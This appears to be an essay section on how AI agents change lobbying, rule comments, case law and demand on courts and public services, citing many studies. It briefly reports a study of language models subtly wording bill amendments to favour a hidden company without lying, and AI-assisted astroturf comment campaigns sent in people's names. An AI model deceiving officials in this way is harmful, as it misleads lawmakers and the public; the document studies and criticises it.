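Some people expect AI to make rules simpler by taking away the income of those who profit from complicated ones. Econlib's *AI vs the Rent Seekers* starts from the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than the public, and accumulate more privileges the longer a country remains stable. Germany's tax advisers earn their living from a tax code that few people can understand, so they have a strong reason to oppose simplifying it. If AI can do their work for a fraction of the price, they will lose their income and be unable to afford lobbying. The article predicts that they will fight back first, for example by demanding that a certified human approve every return an AI prepares.

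Automating American tax preparation did not end the lobbying over it. Software replaced much of the work that people had done by hand, but the companies that sold it then had their own interest in complexity. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Software rules tax preparation but at what cost*, Intuit, which makes TurboTax, lobbied heavily against a Californian plan for return-free filing, in which the tax agency fills in the return. Intuit and two competitors handled nearly 90% of the returns that individuals filed electronically. A company with a large market share has more reason to lobby than thousands of small preparers, each of whom would rather let the others pay for it.

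Part of the opposition would also remain if the industry collapsed. *Tax Maze*, a report by Senator Warren's office, blames both tax preparers and anti-tax groups for stopping the IRS from offering return-free filing. The anti-tax groups don't earn money from preparing returns, and presumably want people to notice what they pay. The Tax Policy Center also points out that many complicated provisions exist to lower somebody's taxes. A company that benefits from a special deduction will defend it whether an accountant or an AI agent claims it.

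An industry can also lose most of its revenue and still afford to lobby. All registered federal lobbying costs about 1% of what American law firms earn. A threatened industry also has more reason to spend money on lobbying, at least for a while.

The prediction looks more plausible for companies that sell general-purpose agents. OpenAI and Meta would lose little if tax returns became simpler, because their agents also shop, write and book travel. If such agents replaced specialised tax software, the companies handling people's taxes would care less about keeping the tax code complicated. But firms that sold specialised compliance agents to banks would be in much the same position as Intuit.

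### Faster changes in case law

Judges also make rules, by deciding cases that later courts follow. In *Hyperlaw*, Thompson (2026) predicts that cheaper legal work will speed this up in some areas of law and possibly slow it down in others. Thompson gives the example of a used van sale. If contracts are cheap to write, the buyer and seller can agree in advance who pays when the battery dies, leaving one less thing to sue over. But if lawsuits are cheap, they may not bother with that much detail. Thompson also expects more disputes to go to trial, for the same reason as in Abramowicz's model of settlement.

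In contract and property law, the result depends on which cost falls further. In tort law, the two sides often have no contract, so nothing offsets the increase in lawsuits. Thompson therefore expects tort law to change fastest. Courts took decades to adapt tort law to railways and factories, but might settle who pays for accidents with driverless cars in ten years or less.

Fast-changing law would make investment riskier. It would also encourage compliance arbitrage. For example, someone with a contract dispute might present it as a tort to take advantage of newer precedents. People who want stable rules might use detailed contracts to keep their disputes out of court.

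This argument is weakest in assuming that more cases produce more precedent. A trial judge's decision generally doesn't bind other judges, and the recent growth in federal lawsuits consists largely of pro se cases that end in dismissal or settlement. The law would change faster only if more cases also reached appeal courts and those courts had time to write new opinions. Thompson also notes that overwhelmed courts might raise filing fees or make it harder to qualify to sue, which would reduce the number of cases. New precedent doesn't always add complexity either, since a clear ruling can end years of argument over what a statute means.

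### Broad standards instead of more detail

Lawmakers can also prohibit a whole category of schemes instead of trying to describe each one, as a general anti-avoidance rule does in tax. Since 2013, Britain has allowed HMRC to cancel the tax advantage from arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". American law has a narrower test, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The distressed asset trust, in which an American paid $20 million, got $20 million back and claimed an $80 million loss, would very likely fail this test even though each step follows a specific rule.

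A standard like this removes much of the value of finding an unusual combination of rules. An AI agent can still find one, but checking each step is no longer enough to show that it works. The tax authority doesn't need to have anticipated the scheme, and Congress doesn't need to pass another exception that creates new boundaries to exploit.

But the threat has to be credible. The trust saves its user $29.6 million in tax. If the fee is $2 million and the penalty is 40% of the tax saved, the scheme stops being worthwhile only when the chance of being caught and losing in court exceeds about two in three. For a secret scheme with few users, the risk may well be lower than that.

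Standards also make the law less certain for people who aren't trying to game it. A company that reorganises for ordinary business reasons may have to pay for a legal opinion that it is acting reasonably, or give up a tax relief that lawmakers wanted it to claim. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, considers legal uncertainty less of a problem than is usually assumed, because people are often just as unsure about the facts and how the law applies to those facts. A precise rule on who counts as an employee, for instance, doesn't help much if nobody can establish who controlled the worker's hours.

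Standards become more expensive to apply when AI agents make arguments cheaper to produce. There is little room to dispute whether a form arrived by 15 April, but two agents can write any number of pages on whether an arrangement was reasonable, and a judge has to read them. Over time, judges' rulings and the tax authority's guidance also add up to a new body of detailed rules.

Applying a standard fairly takes good judgment. Haldane and Madouros wanted fewer, much more experienced bank supervisors working from a shorter rulebook. The IRS would have to decide when a taxpayer's purpose was substantial enough, but it has recently lost many of its most experienced staff.

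## Lobbying and public comments

Companies and other groups spent about $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in the United States in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Annual Top Lobbying Firms Report Reveals $5.3 Billion Industry Spending in 2025*. Taxpayers paid the federal government about a thousand times as much in fiscal 2025. AI agents could increase lobbying enormously if it is this small because it is expensive, but they will change much less if it is small because officials have time to listen to only a few people. For large companies, the evidence favours the second explanation. Written comments on proposed rules are a partial exception, because agencies must consider them and sometimes adopt their wording.

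### The Tullock paradox

Gordon Tullock noticed that people seem to get valuable favours from governments for a tiny fraction of what the favours are worth. Economists call this the Tullock paradox, because contest models like his predict far more spending.

The usual example is a 2004 law that gave American multinationals one year to bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, found that companies got back more than $220 for every dollar they spent lobbying for it. Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009) gives the underlying figures: 93 companies spent $283 million and saved more than $62 billion. The basic contest model, with two sides and an r of 1, predicts total spending of about $31 billion. For it to predict only $283 million, r would have to be about 0.009, and doubling one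 side's effort would then raise its chance of winning from 50% to less than 50.2%.

But the $220 figure exaggerates the return. The researchers chose a law that Congress had passed, while companies also lobby for tax breaks they never get. If one campaign in ten succeeds, the average return on campaigns of this kind would be $22. Companies could also have left their profits abroad, so many would never have paid the 35% tax used to calculate their savings. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor (*Why do firms lobby?*, 2009) that nobody knows whether such a return is normal, because the benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate.

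A company deciding whether to lobby more also needs to know the return on the next dollar, which may be much lower than the average return. Comparing companies can overstate that return, because those with the most foreign profit had the most reason to lobby and would have saved the most anyway. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, a method that uses only differences in lobbying thought to be unrelated to what a company stood to save. For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying went with about $32 million in tax savings, about a seventh of the earlier estimate. A contest model can't easily explain even this lower return, since it predicts that companies will keep spending until another dollar brings in only a dollar. Like the earlier estimate, this one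 covers a single law for which the lobbying succeeded.

In 2003 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why there is so little money in American politics. They concluded that people give to campaigns because they enjoy taking part, not as an investment, according to Wikisum's summary, *Why is there so little money in US politics*. They also found little sign that donations change how legislators vote. Their explanation fits campaign donations better than lobbying, because companies presumably do hire tax lobbyists as an investment.

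Companies spend little on lobbying partly because they can benefit from a tax break without having paid to get it. But cost can't have deterred the large companies that did lobby very much. The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million over two years lobbying for a tax break from which it gained more than $2 billion, and it could easily have spent ten times as much to get a better law. There was probably little else worth buying, because the relevant congressional committees have a limited number of members, who have limited time.

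Clients' recent choices of lobbying firm also suggest that access matters. Sludge's *K Street's Trump Boom* (2026) reports that Ballard Partners earned over $88.1 million from lobbying in 2025, nearly four times as much as the year before. More than 200 new clients paid the firm a total of about $55.6 million, or a little under $280,000 each on average. Better drafting is unlikely to explain this growth. A leading fundraiser for President Trump runs the firm, and the attorney general and the White House chief of staff used to work there.

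If lower writing costs make personal access to officials more valuable, companies may also pay lobbyists more for meetings. Much of that money would be a transfer to well-connected lobbyists, but the higher pay would also give people a reason to spend years building connections.

### What AI has made cheap

To influence a bill, a lobbyist has to notice it, find a change that would help the client, draft the change, argue for it, and get a meeting with a person who can act on it. AI has made noticing bills and drafting changes cheap, and it is starting to help with finding changes that would help the client.

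John Nay's *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023) gave language models a summary of a bill and a company's description of its own business. The models had to decide whether the bill was relevant to the company and explain why. If it was, they drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes. The models were from 2022, and the task was modest, since a program that always answered "not relevant" would have been right 70.9% of the time. Current agents can read whole bills and work for days. Large companies already pay people to watch Congress, so agents mainly help small companies that couldn't afford to.

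Useful changes to a bill are hard to find, because the best ones may be too small for anyone else to notice. For example, a bill might offer a tax credit for equipment that companies install by 31 December. Changing "install" to "order" could be worth millions to a company that has just placed a large order, and most readers would think it was a minor wording fix. An AI agent with access to the company's records could test how changing each deadline, threshold and definition in the bill would affect the company. If each test cost 10 cents, checking 10,000 possible edits would cost $1,000.

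Lobbyists have long done this by hand. An MIT Technology Review essay excerpted on beSpacific calls such changes "microlegislation" and expects AI to make them more common. It describes a 2013 Massachusetts bill that restricted the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Privacy advocates liked the bill, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

*Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024) studies whether models can word an amendment to help a particular company without revealing which one. Its dataset contains 4,439 pairs, each matching one of 936 bills with a company it might affect. The researchers excluded bills longer than 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words, so the results are weak evidence of how well models could hide a favour in a thousand-page budget bill, where it would be harder to write and harder to spot.

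Legislators' staff could ask an AI who gains from each amendment. French ministries already use a model to summarise amendments, according to *LLaMandement* (2024), because a single bill can attract thousands, some meant only to slow parliament down. But the staff don't know what a company has on order, so they may be unable to identify it as the beneficiary. The company still has to persuade a legislator to propose the amendment, which again depends on access.

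### The 2017 broadband comments

Most people who want to influence a rule never meet an official, but they can submit a comment. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and answer the significant ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally.

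New York's attorney general found that about 18 million of the 22 million comments the FCC received on net neutrality were fake. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), an industry group called Broadband for America paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million comments in favour of repealing the net neutrality rules, or about 50 cents each. It bought them through six "lead generators", companies that normally collect consumers' details for marketers. Many of the people whose names they used had never agreed to comment. One man whose name appeared on a comment had been dead for seven years, according to beSpacific's *Fake Comments*. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that a single college student submitted about 7.7 million comments supporting the rules.

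Fortune (2021) reports that the industry campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law. Their suppliers faced small penalties. Three of them agreed in 2023 to pay a total of $615,000, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

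The campaign did not require a language model. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total, so the fakes were easy to find. Farrell and Schneier's *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, written the month the attorney general's report came out, warned that AI would make the next campaign much harder to detect.

The FCC seems to have paid little attention to how many comments it received. Unusually, it cited individual comments in its decision, and an earlier study matched about 1,200 pairs of comments and responses. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale et al., 2026) found about nine times as many further responses without citations. Even so, nearly all of the millions of comments contributed no distinct argument that the FCC answered.

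### Letters and comments written with AI

The best-documented recent case comes from Southern California. In June 2025 the region's air quality board rejected, by 7 votes to 5, a proposal to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its staff estimated that the rules would have prevented nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item, but before this vote it received more than 20,000 opposing messages through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for such campaigns. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that when the agency wrote to a small sample of the senders, five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the message sent in their name.

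Despite that headline, the evidence doesn't show AI swayed the decision. It isn't clear what CiviClick used AI for, and five replies are too few to estimate how many messages were fake. The consultant who ran the campaign said almost 40 local governments and almost 100 groups also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Still, agency insiders thought the messages had almost certainly influenced the board, and two changed votes would have reversed the result. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (March 2026) reported that state lawmakers had asked for an investigation.

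In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether officials can tell when AI wrote a letter, as they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. They had students write letters on six political issues, trained GPT-3 on those letters, and sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. Legislators replied to the AI-written emails only about 2 percentage points less often. The reply rates were virtually identical on gun control and health policy, and differed by about 4 points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

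Some legislators did notice mistakes, such as a letter in which "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father. Today's models would rarely make that mistake, but legislators now know that any letter may be AI-written. A reply doesn't mean that a letter changed anyone's mind, since staff can answer with a standard paragraph. The experiment shows that legislators' offices couldn't reliably filter out AI text even in 2020, but not how much influence the letters had.

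Legislators could once take a letter as evidence that someone cared enough to spend an evening writing it. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) counts such signals of commitment, which take effort to send, among the reasons participation matters in a democracy. If one person with an agent can produce 200 letters, a sensible legislator will give less weight to all letters, even when 200 people who care each wrote one. This does the most harm to people who have no other way to reach the legislator.

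Comment totals are a poor measure of how much of this is happening. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, found that comments on Regulations.gov, the main federal site, rose from an average of about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million in 2016–2025. But volume had grown even faster between the two previous periods, long before language models. A few controversial proposals attract most of the comments.

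Until recently, the official count was also easy to fake without writing anything. The comment form asked how many people a submission represented and added any number up to 999,999 to the total. Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* how they raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about research grants that had received about 164,000. The government removed the question in September 2026.

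### Whether cheap drafting helps people without lobbyists

The law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, so a single well-argued comment can matter more than a million identical ones. Spangher and colleagues used language models to trace 42.3 million comments on rules from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. Agencies directly adopted wording from 10.8% of the comments matched to provisions they had changed, and from 26% of those matched to newly added provisions.

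These shares leave out comments on provisions the agencies left unchanged, and agencies changed only about 13% of the provisions that survived from proposal to final rule. Some agencies may also have planned the new wording before reading the comments. But comments have more effect than the FCC case suggests, and writing a good one requires no personal connections. A tenants' group or small union that can't afford a lobbyist might therefore gain a lot from an agent with legal knowledge that can go through a rule line by line.

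The unequal-cost result from the contest model gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose an industry association and a tenants' group compete over a rule. Writing and access each cost the tenants' group ten times as much as they cost the association, and r is 1 overall. AI then makes writing equally cheap for both but doesn't change what either pays for access.

| | Group's chance of winning | Total spending, as a share of the prize |
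|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 9% | 17% |
| With AI, if writing has an exponent of 0.2 and access 0.8 | 14% | 24% |
| With AI, if writing has an exponent of 0.8 and access 0.2 | 39% | 47% |

So AI would help the group a lot where the agency decides mainly on written arguments, and only a little where personal access matters most. Total spending rises in both cases, as it usually does when a contest becomes more equal, but the agency may learn more about how the rule would affect tenants.

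The table assumes that the group contributes as much as its members' combined losses justify. If they stand to lose $10 million but contribute as though only $1 million were at stake, while the association has $10 million at stake, the group's chance of winning is again 9%, even if both sides face the same costs. Lower drafting costs don't solve this problem. An agent might solve it by finding the people affected and asking each to approve a $5 contribution, as Krier hopes.

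People also need to give the agency something it can use. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) excluded comments shorter than two pages because earlier research had found that they rarely contain substance. Individuals wrote about 80% of the 10,452 excluded comments. An AI agent can easily expand a hundred words into three pages without adding any evidence.

Spangher and colleagues also asked several models to comment on 558 sets of proposed rules and compared the results with people's comments. The models wrote in a similar style, but only 18–30% of their claims matched one that a real commenter had made. They opposed a proposal outright in 5% of their claims, against 30% for people, and GPT-5 mini argued from personal experience in 0.8% of its claims, against 5.8% for people. When models addressed the same point as a real commenter, most of the models agreed most often with government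 bodies and least often with labour unions. Asking them to write as a union representative did little to change this.

This is a problem for someone who asks a chatbot to "write a comment on this rule" and sends the result unchanged. A warehouse worker might know that a safety guard jams in cold weather but get a draft that suggests a longer consultation period instead. However, the models in the test weren't writing for anyone who had a view on the rule, and newer models may behave differently. A worker who tells the agent about the guard should get a comment that mentions it. How much agents help people without lobbyists therefore depends on how much those people tell them, and on whether the agents ask what they know.

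### Lobbying in 2025 and 2026

Federal lobbying spending grew unusually fast in 2025. In the first nine months, it was 13.1% higher than a year earlier, or 7.7% after inflation, according to ScheerPost's *As Lobbying Revenue Grows at Record Pace, Trump-Aligned Firms Reap the Biggest* (2025). The year's total passed $5 billion for the first time, according to OpenSecrets figures reported by The Hilltop (2026). *Some Firms Break Lobbying Revenue Records Again* (Knezevich, 2026) reports that several firms had their best quarter ever in early 2026.

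Government policy explains the growth in lobbying better than AI does. Bloomberg Government counted 42% more filings about trade in 2025 than in 2024 and 20% more about tax, in a year of new tariffs and a large tax law. A lobbyist quoted in *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* said that chief executives were suddenly calling about trade themselves. AI appears in the filings as a subject of lobbying. OpenAI increased its federal lobbying spending by nearly 70%, to nearly $3 million.

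Lobbying reports can't show much about AI's effect because they list the client, the lobbyists, the issues and the payment, but not how many drafts or letters the money bought. If a firm now produces ten times as many drafts for the same fee, as the basic contest model predicts, its reports look the same as before. The Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* says that some spending also appears twice in the records, once from the client and once from the lobbying firm. Federal reports don't cover campaigns like the one against the Southern California rules, and the public still doesn't know who paid for that campaign or how much.

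## How courts and agencies respond to the extra volume

Everyone who claims a benefit from an American agency has a right to a decision, so the agency can't set aside a million claims as it can a million identical comments on a proposed rule. An agency with more claims than it can handle can make filing harder, work faster, or change the service so that fewer people need to file. Making filing harder is usually the quickest option, but it also keeps out people with good claims.

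### Where demand has risen

"Agentic flooding" is a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that strains a public service. Schmitz and colleagues had a language model with web search list 2,288 government services in 12 countries where it might be happening, and kept 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make filing easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a credible source that blamed AI. Government officials blamed AI in 58 cases, and outside sources such as newspapers and legal publications did in the other 26.

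Flooding can mean more requests, or longer or more complicated ones. Requests became longer or more complicated in 76 of the cases and more numerous in 50; both happened in 42. Some submissions to German social courts ran to over 4,000 pages. A limit of two complaints a year would not restrict the length of each complaint.

This method can't show that AI caused any of the surges, or how large its effect was. Only 25 of the cases have figures over time, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT was released. Officials tend to notice AI when the prose looks machine-written, so they would probably miss it on forms that only allow short answers. Still, it would be odd if officials in so many countries had each independently made the mistake of linking the surges to AI.

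A surge in court cases is easy to overstate. Schmitz and colleagues write that some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI. According to NRV (2026), a German judges' association, the 55% refers only to urgent applications in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which ask for a quick provisional order when someone can't wait for a full judgment. Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) shows that ordinary suits there rose by 9.3% to 66,308, which was still about a quarter below their 2018 level.

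Urgent applications kept growing in 2026. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports that urgent applications concerning jobcentres, which pay basic income support, were 125% higher nationally from January to July than a year earlier. Objections to jobcentres' decisions rose 31% and ordinary suits 19%. *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026) reports that the president of the Federal Social Court blames AI for the growth in urgent cases and warns that it could block the courts. But the expert report behind Sell's figures suggests growing hardship as one cause, and a campaign group says that jobcentres have become harsher. Lawyers are also hard to find, partly because the state pays them only €42 to advise a poor client and €102 to take the case up with an agency.

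Some complaint services have seen larger increases. Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have risen fivefold since 2022, and those to England's Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026). The US total doesn't show how many complaints came from companies that file for many customers at once. In England, Parliament strengthened social tenants' rights in 2023, which probably would have increased complaints even without AI.

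The main change for many British councils is longer complaints. According to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), an organisation of council lawyers says most complaints are now ten times as long as they used to be, and the longest known one ran to about 200 pages. Some letters cite foreign court cases that don't apply in Britain, but staff still have to work out whether there is a real grievance. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* names consultations on local plans, where residents comment on what councils want to allow, as one of two British examples of rising demand. Transport for London, by contrast, received only 5% more information requests in 2025–26 than in its previous record year. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, calls the evidence for AI's role in Britain circumstantial and anecdotal, but would be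 surprised if AI had no effect. That also seems a fair reading of the evidence from other countries.

### Many of the claims are valid

According to Sell, in 2025 about a third of completed suits against German jobcentres led to at least a partial correction, as did between a quarter and a third of objections. The agency's errors or omissions accounted for 51% of the successful objections. Recovering a wrongly withheld benefit enforces a rule and shouldn't count as rent-seeking. Much of the added demand is probably of this kind.

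The additional claims may be weaker on average. In Saxony, claimants won 26.3% of the suits that courts decided in 2022, 23.4% in 2024 and 21.2% in 2025, according to Medienservice Sachsen. But many of the additional claims can be good even if the success rate falls. Suppose 33 of 100 claims succeed, and AI agents then bring in 50 more, of which 12 succeed. The success rate falls from 33% to 30%. An agency that blocked the new claims would avoid 38 bad ones but deny 12 people money they are owed.

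American judges also see a mixture of weak and sound claims. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) describes a federal magistrate judge in Colorado who reads stacks of filings by people without lawyers. Many of them can't afford a lawyer, and others have cases too weak or too small to interest one. A small case may still be sound, such as a tenant's claim for a $2,000 deposit.

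People also ask AI for legal help without filing anything. One in six people in Britain with a legal problem turn to it for advice, according to JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes one person who asked a chatbot to rewrite their lawyer's email in plain language. Another used a chatbot to check up on a solicitor who had used Google Maps to verify a building's height.

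Agents lower administrative burden, the learning, paperwork and stress of dealing with government. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%. Many budgets leave little room for such a rise. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on past numbers of claimants.

A fixed budget can make people with valid claims compete for the same money. If 100,000 people qualify for a benefit and 60,000 of them claim £1,000 each, it costs £60 million. If agents raise the number of claimants to 90,000 and the government won't spend more, it has to cut the payment to £667. The original claimants lose a third of their money, although nobody has made a false claim. The government could pay £1,000 each only because 40,000 eligible people didn't claim, probably those least able to cope with the paperwork.

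### Which services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues built a risk matrix that rates the likelihood of flooding separately from the damage it would do. Flooding is more likely when capable agents are widely available and can easily use the service's website. It is also more likely when a successful request is worth a lot, and when filing used to take a lot of effort, which suggests that many people didn't file. The damage depends on how much spare capacity the service has, whether the law requires a full answer to every request, and whether the budget can absorb more successful claims.

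Voluntary tax returns, for example, take effort and can bring a refund, so cheap help should produce more of them, but each person can file only one a year. A court claim can also be valuable, and courts often set few limits on the number or length of claims a person files. Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk in services like these, where a request is worth money and the difficulty of filing has kept people away. The matrix is based on theory and earlier surges, and nobody has tested its predictions.

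The strain so far is moderate. The president of the social court in Duisburg links a jump in urgent cases largely to AI, but the court's backlog grew by only 4.4% in 2025. The average ordinary case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8 the year before, according to Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025*.

### Charging people to file

Governments had responded explicitly in just over half of the 84 cases, mostly with small steps such as guidance on using AI, though they have several stronger options.

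| Response | Effect on number of requests | Effect on length | Who is likely to lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing fees | Fewer | Little | People with little money or small claims |
| Refundable deposits | Fewer, mainly weak ones | Little | People who can't spare the cash |
| Loser-pays rules | Fewer weak ones | Often longer | People who can't risk a large bill |
| Length limits | More, if people split their claims | Shorter | People with complicated cases |
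| Rate limits tied to digital identity | Fewer | Little | People without a digital identity or with many real grievances |
| AI triage and drafting | None directly | None directly | People whose unusual case the software misreads |
| More staff | More, if shorter waits attract claims | None directly | Users of whatever loses funding |
| Automatic payment | Fewer | Shorter | People missing from official records |
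| Simpler entitlements | Fewer disputes | Shorter | People with unusual needs |

Agencies can introduce fees quickly because many already have a way to take payments. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated requests. In the United States, filing a lawsuit costs from under $100 in some small-claims courts to over $400 in federal court (Arbel, *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*).

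A fee deters claims with a low expected value, but these aren't always the weak ones. Suppose one person has a 70% chance of winning $200 and another has a 10% chance of winning $2,000. The first claim is worth $140 on average and the second $200. With a $150 fee that even winners can't recover, only the weaker claim is worth filing.

From 2013, Britain charged up to £1,200 to bring a case to an employment tribunal, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The share that succeeded did not rise, so the fees apparently did little to filter out bad claims. The Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017 because they blocked access to justice. Fee waivers can protect poor claimants, but they also remove the deterrent for anyone who qualifies. Many countries don't allow fees for welfare applications.

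A refundable deposit distinguishes better between the two claims. If each person puts down $250 and gets it back by winning, the person with a 70% chance expects to gain $65, while the person with a 10% chance expects to lose $25. British employment tribunals can already require a deposit of up to £1,000 from someone who wants to continue with an argument that has little prospect of success. A judge has to read the argument first, though, so this saves hearing time but not the time spent reading the initial filing. A deposit on every claim would avoid that reading, but it would shut out people who don't have $250 to spare, even if their claim is good.

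### When the loser pays

In most American lawsuits, each side pays its own lawyers whoever wins, while in England the loser usually also pays much of the winner's bill. Suppose a case costs each side $5,000. Someone with a 10% chance of winning $60,000 expects to gain $1,000 if each side pays its own costs, but to lose $3,000 if the loser pays for both. Someone with an 80% chance of winning $5,000 expects to lose $1,000 under the American rule, but to gain $2,000 if the loser pays for both. Loser-pays rules therefore discourage weak claims and make small, strong ones worth bringing.

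But the rule also changes how much each side spends. In the basic contest model, two evenly matched sides fighting over $100,000 spend $25,000 each. Suppose the loser must also repay a share k of the winner's costs. A side that spends x against an opponent's y has a chance x/(x + y) of getting back kx, and a chance y/(x + y) of having to pay ky. The difference simplifies to k(x − y), so its expected profit is:

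100,000 · x/(x + y) − (1 − k)x − ky

If the loser repays a share k of the winner's costs, each extra dollar a side spends costs it only 1 − k dollars on average, because spending more also makes it more likely to be repaid. Both sides therefore spend more, at $25,000/(1 − k) each. If the loser repays half of the winner's costs, each side spends $50,000, and together they spend as much as the claim is worth.

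From 1980 to 1985, Florida required the losing side in medical malpractice cases to pay the winner's legal fees. Consistent with the model, plaintiffs dropped more of their claims under this rule, and defendants spent more on the cases that went ahead.

Fixing the amount the loser repays the winner for legal costs limits the escalation. If the loser in the $100,000 case pays $10,000 however much the winner spent, each side spends $30,000. Since 2023, England has fixed the costs a winner can recover in most claims worth up to £100,000.

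Loser-pays rules are particularly hard on people who use AI agents to represent themselves. They have almost no costs to recover if they win, but could owe thousands for the other side's lawyer if they lose. That risk may well lead a cautious person to give up a good case, but it does little to deter someone with no savings from pursuing a bad one.

### Limits on length and frequency

Some British public bodies have begun to cap the length of complaints or require a fixed template. American appeals courts began limiting the length of briefs much earlier. Arbel considers word limits a crude tool, because writing briefly takes skill that not everybody can afford, and doubts that they will work against AI, which is excellent at summarising. But limits are meant to save reading time, so an AI agent that cuts a complaint from 40 pages to two serves their purpose. It also helps people who couldn't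 have shortened the text themselves. The more serious weakness is that an agent can split one long complaint into twenty short ones.

Limits on how often people file are therefore also necessary. Courts already limit vexatious litigants, people who bring large numbers of meritless cases, and may require them to get permission before starting another. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, has asked for reform because individual claimants bring many obviously hopeless cases in the social courts.

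If everyone logs in with a verified digital identity, software can count each person's requests and enforce a limit. Over 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, although the quality varies greatly. Agencies that can't verify identity this way have to rely on rougher methods. For example, Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation by IP address, which can also shut out unrelated people on the same network.

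A strict limit on how many challenges a person can file would hurt the people an agency treats worst. In German benefit law, a decision becomes binding if nobody challenges it in time, so a household that receives five wrong decisions in a year has to object five times. If it could object only twice a year, the other three decisions would become binding. A better rule would let people exceed the limit with permission, or would count only the challenges they lost.

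Governments can also target companies that file in bulk for profit. After a surge in objections to property valuations, the Netherlands stopped middlemen from collecting fees on certain requests.

### More staff, or AI that reads

Hiring more people keeps nobody out, but it costs a lot. American federal courts have a budget of $9.4 billion a year. Arbel points out that even if the government abolished civil legal aid and gave the courts its entire $2.7 billion, they could grow by at most 30%, while he considers a doubling of litigation plausible. Extra staff would improve decisions, because judges with fewer cases put more work into each one. Arbel cites research by the legal scholar Bert Huang, who found that American appeals courts gave unrelated civil cases lighter scrutiny after a surge in appeals from government agencies.

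Arbel's preferred response is to give judges AI too. One tool would label every document in a case with a one-line summary. Another would pull out exact wording, such as the date by which a seller had to hand over a house. A judge could also ask questions in plain language, such as whether a brief mentions a meeting in Switzerland. The judge would still check any important fact and decide the case. Arbel thinks the debate about robot judges distracts from these ordinary uses.

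Agencies have started to respond with AI tools, introducing them in 21 of the 84 flooding cases. Brazilian authorities use them to detect fake medical certificates in disability benefit claims. Wiltshire Council in England is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. LGSCO, the English ombudsman for local government and social care, has a chatbot that explains what the ombudsman can and can't look into and guides people through complaining. This could save everyone time if it redirects people with complaints the ombudsman has no power to investigate.

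AI tools are harder for courts and agencies to test than to buy. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues found that existing tests of AI agents don't meet the legal and procedural requirements of public bodies (*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*). Laws in many countries also restrict automated decisions.

The main objection to having AI read what AI wrote is that parties will file even more as writing gets cheaper. In the licence example, when a page costs $1 to write, the two firms file 500,000 pages, which cost the ministry $2.5 million to read at $5 each. If AI can read a page for 10 cents, the bill drops to $50,000. But if the price of writing then falls to 2 cents, the same $500,000 of spending by the firms produces 25 million pages, and the bill is $2.5 million again. The ministry's bill will rise unless reading gets cheaper at least as fast as writing.

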